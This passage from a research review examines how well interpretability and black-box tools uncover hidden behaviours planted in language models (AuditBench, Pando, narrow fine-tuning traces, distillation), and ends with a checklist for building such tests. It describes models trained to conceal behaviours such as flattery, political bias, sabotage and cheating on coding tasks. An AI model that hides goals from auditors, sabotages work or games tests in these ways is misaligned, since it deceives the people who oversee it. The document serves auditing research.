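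The last row of the table weakens the case for gradients. It shows the score of a program that is given only the ten examples, generates many decision trees that fit them and takes a majority vote. The program did about as well as GPT-5.1 did with gradients. It has the advantage of being built to look for a tree, which is the form the rule takes, but its score shows that GPT-5.1 had not extracted all the information in the examples. Relevance patching beat the program by about 3 points when models gave no reasons or true ones, and by only 0.2 points when they gave false ones.

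### Fourteen hidden behaviours and thirteen sets of tools

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) covers behaviours closer to those that worry developers, with 14 planted in Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, need a particular context.

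Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by training some models on conversations that demonstrate it and others on documents that describe it. To reduce how often the models revealed the behaviour, they then trained one copy of each version to imitate answers that reveal nothing and another with KTO, which also penalises answers that reveal the behaviour. This produced 56 models. In tests before this second stage of training, about 51% of responses from models trained on documents stated the hidden behaviour, compared with about 9% from models trained on conversations. After KTO, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

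The investigator was an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5. In all 13 set-ups it could talk to the model and set the model's system prompt, and in 12 of them it also had an extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if a language model judged that at least one of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran every set-up 16 times on every model.

Conversation alone succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool succeeded in 58.0%. It had the model continue raw text outside the chat format, using many varied prompts written by a helper model. With the helper, having the model write the user's next message succeeded in 53.2% of runs, and prefilling in 51.6%. When the agent had to write its own inputs, each of the three techniques succeeded in about 35% of runs. The agent never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without the helper.

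These tools are black-box because they need only the model's text. White-box tools, which read or change the model's activations, did less well. The five that Sheshadri and colleagues tested raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the weaker secrecy training. On models trained with KTO, they lowered success by almost 4 points on average. Adding a vector meant to make the model more honest was the worst option overall, with a 22.3% success rate. It often made the model claim faults it didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

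SAEs helped in some cases. One model is sceptical of laws that regulate AI. On one version of this model, the agent discovered the scepticism in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with SAE features, several of which concerned AI governance. But prefilling with the helper succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

In other cases the agent failed to use good evidence. For one model that cheats on impossible programming tasks, SAE features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked generic questions about code and missed the cheating. A low score can therefore mean that the tool produced no useful evidence or that the agent misread the evidence. A stronger agent might change the ranking.

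### An exact rule, a described behaviour and a broad objective

*Pando* has the most exact ground truth of the three experiments. The designer knows every field and threshold, and researchers can score an inferred rule by counting correct predictions. But the rule describes the model's answers, and Zhong and colleagues don't claim that the model computes them with a tree. Researchers therefore can't use *Pando* to check whether a proposed circuit is correct, as they could with a planted mechanism.

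The ground truth in *AuditBench* is a written description of each model's behaviour, which the model may fit only loosely. Sheshadri and colleagues checked that all 56 models show their behaviour more than the original Llama does. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter test to 13 of the models. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and exceed the rate of the untrained Qwen3-14B by a margin of 20 percentage points. Only seven of the 13 passed. If a model rarely shows its planted behaviour, a tool's failure to find that behaviour is weak evidence against the tool.

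The scoring also doesn't penalise wrong guesses, so an agent could list ten common chatbot faults and sometimes be right without learning anything about the model. Researchers could measure this by giving the agent the original Llama and counting how often its guesses match each planted behaviour. They should also include harmless models, as Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) did in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. Their audit caught three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and raised no false alarm about two harmless ones.

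Marks and colleagues' ground truth is the broadest and the least certain. The list of 52 flaws is exact, but the objective behind them is inferred from how the model generalised, and other objectives might fit the same behaviour. A tool's score also depends on whether it has to find the behaviours or their cause. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe its own planted behaviours. With these weights, the Llama replication described 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with two without them, but it never stated that it was trying to get high scores from reward models.

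### What a black-box baseline needs

A tool deserves credit only for what it adds to the best investigation possible without it. Zhong and colleagues make this precise. Let *A*₀ be the highest accuracy that any investigator could reach from the examples and the model's stated reasons, and *A*₁ the highest with the tool's output as well. Then

0 ≤ *A*₁ − *A*₀ ≤ √(*I*/2)

where *I* measures how much information the tool's output provides about the model's answer to a new input, beyond what the investigator already has. If *I* is zero, the tool can't help an ideal investigator.

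Real investigators are not ideal, so a tool may help them notice something they overlooked in the examples even when *I* is zero. The tree-searching program shows that GPT-5.1 could have benefited from this kind of help. A fair baseline therefore has to have access to the black-box evidence and use it well.

Researchers should give the white-box tool and the black-box baseline the same investigator and the same number of queries, and put as much work into the baseline as into the tool. In *AuditBench*, the text completion baseline rose from about 35% to 58% when a helper model wrote the prompts, so a mediocre white-box tool could look useful against the lower figure. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reduces this problem by tuning the settings of both black-box and white-box methods on a separate validation set.

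White-box tools can also perform poorly because of their design. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a better honesty vector, applied more carefully, found 83–91% of the hidden behaviours in the *AuditBench* models trained on documents, up from 35–39% with the original honesty tool. However, text completion with the helper had already reached 83–87% on those models.

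The baseline should also include any outside information available to the tool. If interpreting an SAE relies on the training data, an investigator without the SAE should be able to search the same data. If a model gives truthful explanations of itself when prompted, the baseline should include prompting it for them.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) applied a strict baseline to behaviours that nobody had planted. The investigator had to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

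The baseline investigator saw only the conversation and the proposed edit. Other investigators could also use SAEs, natural language autoencoders or activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. None of the three tools improved the predictions for either of the two target models, and this held for investigators from three language model families. The tools' outputs usually included both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that caused it, but almost never the causal link between them.

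The researchers did not let the investigator run the edited prompt, because that would have revealed the answer. A real auditor could run it, so the experiment doesn't measure how useful the tools would be in a full audit. But all three tools had helped in earlier audits of models with planted behaviours, which raises the possibility that planting a behaviour makes it easier for these tools to find.

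## Checking that a planted behaviour is not unrealistically easy or hard to find

A flaw that arises in ordinary training develops alongside everything else the model learns. Researchers who plant a behaviour usually fine-tune a finished model on data mostly about that behaviour. This can leave marks that a natural flaw wouldn't, making the behaviour easier for an interpretability tool to find. It can also damage the model in ways that make the behaviour harder to find. Either way, a tool's score on the test model would be a poor guide to its performance on a model whose flaw arose naturally.

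### The trace that narrow fine-tuning leaves

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) looked for such marks in 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, such as that cakes should be baked at 450°F. Six had trained on harmful advice about medicine, money or extreme sports, and six hid a secret word in a guessing game. The last model had learned to prefer cats by training on lists of numbers.

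The researchers compared each model with the one it had started from:

1. Run both models on 10,000 pieces of ordinary text and record the middle layer's activations at each of the first five tokens.
2. Subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and average over the texts, which gives one vector δ for each of the five positions.
3. Translate δ into words by inserting a scaled copy of it into the model in place of a token's activations and looking at which tokens the model predicts next. This technique is called Patchscope.
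4. Add a scaled copy of δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated requests.

The text in the first step is unrelated to the fine-tuning, yet δ revealed the fine-tuning topic. At the best position, 20–80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to that topic, depending on the model. When the researchers asked a steered cake model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it produced text resembling a baking manual.

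They then gave these results to an investigator agent running GPT-5. With each query, the agent could send one prompt to both models. A grader scored the agent's description of the fine-tuning from 1 to 5. For the models with false facts, a grade of 2 required the right topic and higher grades required specific facts.

| What the agent had | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
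| The trace and 5 queries | 91% | 30% |
| The trace and no queries | 82% | 24% |
| No trace and 50 queries | 39% | 1% |

The trace seems specific to narrow fine-tuning, since ordinary chat training left little or none. It was also strong enough that the agent did about as well in a harder comparison. For some of the models with false facts, the researchers subtracted the activations of the version from before chat training, so δ also included everything chat training had changed.

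Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every document is about cake, a model can lower its loss by leaning towards cake all the time. To test this, they undid the change along δ and left the rest of the fine-tuned activations *h* alone:

*h*′ = *h* − δ (δ · (*h* − *h*₀)) / ‖δ‖²

where *h*₀ is the original model's activations on the same text. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents in all three models tested, so the models were using the trace. It lowered the loss on ordinary text in two of them, as overfitting would predict. In the third, replacing activations along other directions also did damage, so the result says little about the trace.

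If narrow data cause the trace, broader data should weaken it. The researchers kept 40,000 documents about false facts and added varying amounts of ordinary text. Adding 4,000 ordinary texts weakened the trace considerably, and with 40,000 the agent's average grade stayed at or below 2. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially a small Llama model, so some of the improvement in realism may have come from planting a weaker behaviour.

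### One quirk, many ways to train it

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tried to hold the strength of the behaviour fixed and vary only the training. They planted three harmless quirks in OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, using base models with about a billion parameters each. The quirks were believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in answers about military topics.

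Each quirk was trained into each base model in seven ways. Integrated training adds quirk examples to the data for the model's original preference training, where they make up less than 2.5% of about 378,000 pairs of answers. The other six methods fine-tune a finished model on preference pairs, demonstrations of the quirk or documents that describe it, either alone or mixed equally with unrelated data. This gives 42 models. Another 14 repeat the OLMo cake models with the training data in a different order, and five repeat OLMo submarine models with newly generated data, for a total of 61.

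The researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until models trained to have the same quirk showed it about equally often. On average, the quirks appeared in about 29% of responses for cakes, 12% for Italian food and 76% for submarines, compared with about 3%, 3% and 15–21% in the original models. Most trained models were within 6 percentage points of the integrated one, though some cake models trained on documents were slightly further below it. For a rare quirk, 6 points is a loose match. One OLMo model favoured Italian food in 14.5% of responses and another in 9.2%, a ratio of more than 1.5.

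Four interpretability methods were then used to look for the quirks: activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that corrects for changes between layers. Each was applied to the difference in activations, on unrelated text, between the model with the quirk and an earlier version without it. For the two lenses, the score is the total probability on words that a judge considers relevant to the quirk. The table gives the logit lens's best score over three layers for the OLMo submarine models.

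| Training | Responses with the quirk | Probability on relevant words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated | 80.5% | 0.03 |
| Preference pairs, mixed | 77.5% | 0.10 |
| Preference pairs only | 74.9% | 0.21 |
| Demonstrations, mixed | 76.6% | 0.16 |
| Demonstrations only | 75.2% | 0.69 |

The scores differ by a factor of 20, and the model that mentions submarines most often has the lowest score. The table omits the two models trained on documents because an investigator could guess their quirk from ordinary answers, without any interpretability method.

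How the training methods ranked by score depended on the quirk. For the cake quirk, the OLMo models trained on documents had the highest logit-lens scores, about 0.02, and those trained on demonstrations scored below 0.001. Integrated training was more consistent, with the lowest or second-lowest scores for activation oracles and steering on nearly every quirk in both base models. The integrated Italian-food model had the highest logit-lens score in its group, but that score came from a layer where it didn't exceed the researchers' noise estimate.

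### Distilled models

Integrated training takes about four hours on four large processors and requires the developer's original training data. Szablewski and colleagues therefore also tried distillation, in which a student model trains on the answers of a teacher model that already has the quirk. They made 96 students, each starting from whichever of the two base models its teacher had not used, because a student with the same base model as its teacher can pick up traits from hidden patterns in the teacher's answers.

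Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in students of trained teachers, although the students showed the quirk about as often as their teachers did. The oracles identified it only 5.6% of the time in students whose teachers had trained on preference pairs, compared with 10.8% for models with integrated training.

The researchers suggest that fine-tuning data often have an unnatural style, which makes a quirk easier to detect. The student learns from the teacher's ordinary answers and doesn't pick up that style. Some students were still easy to read. Their teachers were unmodified models prompted to show the quirk, and these teachers often showed it in the wrong contexts as well. It is unclear whether the students were easy to read because of how they learned the quirk or because they learned it too broadly.

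### Why mixing in other data gave different results

Minder and colleagues had found that mixing in unrelated data reliably weakened the trace. But when Szablewski and colleagues compared eight pairs of OLMo models, mixing substantially lowered the activation oracle's accuracy in two pairs, substantially raised it in two, and made little difference in the other four.

Minder and colleagues kept the number of documents about the planted facts fixed, so the facts became weaker as they added other text, whereas Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength of the quirk fixed, which sometimes took much more training. Their Gemma cake model reached its target rate with 384 preference pairs alone, but needed 6,144 when they mixed in an equal number of unrelated pairs. The extra training could offset any effect the unrelated data had in hiding the quirk.

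They also trained on far fewer documents, at most 1,440 including the unrelated ones, compared with 40,000 for Minder and colleagues, who had found that training on fewer documents leaves a weaker trace. Studies of mixing should probably report its effect both with the number of documents fixed and with the behaviour's strength fixed.

### Other influences on the scores

The wording of the training data mattered even when the quirk and the training method stayed the same. Submarine models trained on newly generated data were generally harder to read than those trained on rewritten answers from existing datasets. Changing the base model sometimes changed the ranking of the training methods. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, but Szablewski and colleagues tested this only on the cake quirk, which was already hard to detect, so the scores had little room to vary.

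Activation oracles and the logit lens generally did worse without access to the earlier model, and the differences between training methods changed. For the Italian food behaviour, the activation oracle scored about the same for every training method when it was given only the trained model's activations, but its scores varied widely between methods when it was given the change in activations from the earlier model. An auditor of a new commercial model may not have an earlier version that is known to be free of the flaw.

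On unrelated prompts, an SAE revealed almost nothing about the quirks. The researchers ran it on 12 Gemma models and counted how many of the most strongly changed features had labels related to the quirk. Only one model scored above the noise threshold, at 0.062 against 0.057. The threshold was the 95th percentile of the estimated noise, so at least one of 12 independent scores would exceed it by chance 46% of the time. On prompts about military topics, all five models with the submarine quirk exceeded it, but an auditor would need to know the topic to choose those prompts. These results come from one SAE on one layer of a small model, so they don't rule out better results with other SAEs, layers or models.

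### Damage that the quirk rate doesn't reveal

A model can show its planted behaviour at the right rate and still be a poor stand-in for a normal model. Wang and colleagues propose three criteria for a sound model organism:

- **Installation.** It shows the behaviour when the trigger is present and rarely when it is absent.
- **Preserved abilities.** Its general knowledge and the quality of its conversation stay close to the original model's.
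- **Natural outputs.** Its written reasoning and its activations on ordinary text don't give away that someone has altered it.

To measure how natural the reasoning is, they show a language model some maths solutions written by the original and altered models, then ask it which model wrote a new solution. The score is 2(1 − accuracy), capped at 1, so the altered model gets a perfect score if the language model does no better than chance.

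They applied these tests to 80 of the *Pando* models, which answer yes or no by a hidden rule. The models' chat quality averaged 85.7% of the original model's, but their reasoning scored only 46.7% for naturalness, which means the judge identified the source about 77% of the time. When the researchers planted the same rules with preference pairs, chat quality rose to about 94% and naturalness to about 88%, and the models still followed their rules on at least 95% of test inputs.

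Retraining also tended to improve the logit lens's results most on the models that had regained the most knowledge and chat quality. In one model whose decisions depended heavily on a car's brand, "BMW" moved much closer to the top of the logit lens's output in cases where the brand led to a "no". The investigator's accuracy rose from 56% to 76%.

Comparing models before and after retraining turned out to be important. Among the released *Pando* models, those with better general abilities were easier to audit, even for an investigator that saw only ten of the model's answers and whose success could not have depended on those abilities. The correlation arose because some models had simpler rules, which are easier to infer and also do less damage to a model's general abilities when researchers train them in. Some decision trees have branches that make no difference to the answer, and for half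 of the trees of depth 2, a single field was enough to reproduce every answer in the sample. The correlation disappeared once Wang and colleagues accounted for how simple the rules were.

They also found that in 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' OLMo models, the logit lens, applied without the earlier model, placed more probability on words related to the quirk when the model had better general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). Activation oracles showed no such pattern. Models trained on preference pairs had more knowledge and higher logit-lens scores than models trained on demonstrations or documents, so the correlation may reflect the training method rather than the knowledge.

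The scores behind this correlation are also very small. For submarines, the best model put 0.087% of the probability on relevant words and the worst put 0.016%. Szablewski and colleagues had found that scores this small at the same layer did not exceed their noise estimate. Preference training may simply make a model's activations easier to translate into specific words of any kind. Scoring each model on the words for another model's quirk would test this.

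### Lost abilities and leaked training text

Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026), an informal research note, reports similar damage in other released models, including some from *AuditBench*. Most did about as well as their original models on a test of general knowledge but followed instructions less reliably and made less consistent choices between outcomes. One model always used its reasoning format correctly before fine-tuning, but only 56% of the time afterwards.

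Some models also repeated their training text. Documents used to plant behaviours in *AuditBench* describe a fictional AI system called PRISM-4. Of 18,584 completions from the Qwen versions trained on such documents, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer. Arcadia Alignment examined 300 of these mentions and judged that 41% had no connection to the prompt. About half of those unconnected mentions also described the hidden behaviour. If the sample is representative, roughly 3% of all completions revealed the behaviour when nothing in the prompt called for it.

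Commenters on the note disputed how much damage there was. One of *AuditBench*'s developers explained that the team had deliberately trained the Qwen models without reasoning, which probably caused the broken format, and that its main results came from Llama models. Another commenter pointed out that a model trained to be poetic or flattering can be expected to follow precise instructions less well. These are fair objections to the claim of general damage, but they don't explain the leaks. A separate team replied that leaks are common in other public model organisms too. Its tool finds completions to which the altered model assigns much higher probability than a reference model does, and the team reported that an agent using the tool detected 73% of *AuditBench*'s behaviours on average.

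### Repairing a damaged model

Wang and colleagues recommend planting behaviours with preference pairs and then merging the weights part of the way back towards the original model:

*W* = (1 − *q*)*W*₀ + *qW*₁

where *W*₀ is the original weights, *W*₁ the fine-tuned weights, and *q* how much of the change to keep.

They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with three planted medical biases, such as recommending more aggressive treatment for young patients. In one model with this age bias, reducing *q* from 1 to 0.8 left the bias as strong as before and moved the model's medical accuracy and reasoning closer to the original's. At 0.6 and below, the bias became too weak to count as planted. The average benefit of merging was small because models trained on preference pairs already scored well on abilities and naturalness. For the age bias, merging raised the combined score from 0.958 to 0.970.

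They advise against mixing in chat data by default. In all six comparisons, mixing made the reasoning less natural because the models copied the style of the added chats. With one dataset, 11.1% of the reasoning contained bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model. Their medical models also had almost no readable trace in the activations before mixing, so there was little for mixing to remove. Minder and colleagues, whose models did have a strong trace, recommend mixing in as much chat data as possible without losing the behaviour. Both recommendations make sense for the models they came from, and a researcher can choose between them by measuring the trace first.

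### Easier for one method and harder for another

Narrow fine-tuning seems to make planted behaviours too easy to find, while the damage Wang and colleagues measured seems to make them harder to find. Both findings can be true because interpretability methods differ in what they rely on.

A method that subtracts the original model's activations benefits from any constant shift that fine-tuning adds. If real flaws leave no such shift, the method's score on the test model is too high. A method that translates the model's own activations into words needs those activations to stay intact, so fine-tuning that damages them can lower its score. Scores for black-box methods can be too high or too low. Leaked documents help an investigator who only reads the model's text, but one of the released *Pando* models gave no explanation when asked for one, because it had learned to stop after "yes" or "no".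 A black-box baseline measured on such a model would be too low.

Results from the medical models suggest that even the direction of the effect can depend on the behaviour. For a bias about Asian patients, the Jacobian lens showed more bias-related words in models with better medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). For a bias about women, it showed fewer in models with better chat quality (−0.40). Researchers therefore can't correct for unrealistic training by lowering every score by the same amount.

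Researchers also can't assume that the hardest test model is the most realistic. Integrated training is closer to how a flaw might arise in development, but its designers still wrote the quirk into the data and changed only one stage of training. Distilled models are useful as difficult cases, but their low scores don't show that a naturally arising flaw would be equally hard to find.

### A checklist for building and reporting a test

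1. Before training, write down the behaviour, what should trigger it and what will count as finding it. If the behaviour is a rule, check that a simpler rule doesn't give the same answers.
2. Plant several different behaviours, each in more than one base model and by more than one training method. Include preference pairs and a distilled model, and integrated training if the original data are available.
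3. Measure how often each model shows the behaviour with and without the trigger. Match the rates between versions and report them, with ratios as well as percentage points when the behaviour is rare.
4. Compare each model with its original on general knowledge, conversation, following instructions and style of reasoning. If it has lost much, retrain it on preference pairs or merge it towards the original, then repeat the third step.
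5. Look for leaks and traces. Sample completions on unrelated prompts and search them for the training text, then apply Minder and colleagues' method to the activations. If the trace is strong, mix in other data and repeat the third and fourth steps.
6. Let a blind investigator with no interpretability tools examine the model, with the same budget as the investigators who will have them. If it finds the behaviour easily, the model can't show what a tool adds.
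7. Run each tool with and without access to the original model, and report the two results separately.
8. Estimate the noise by scoring the tool's output on the original model and on models with other planted behaviours, as if they had the behaviour in question.
9. Report the score for every version as well as the average. State any remaining leaks, traces or lost abilities, and which of the compared methods each is likely to favour.
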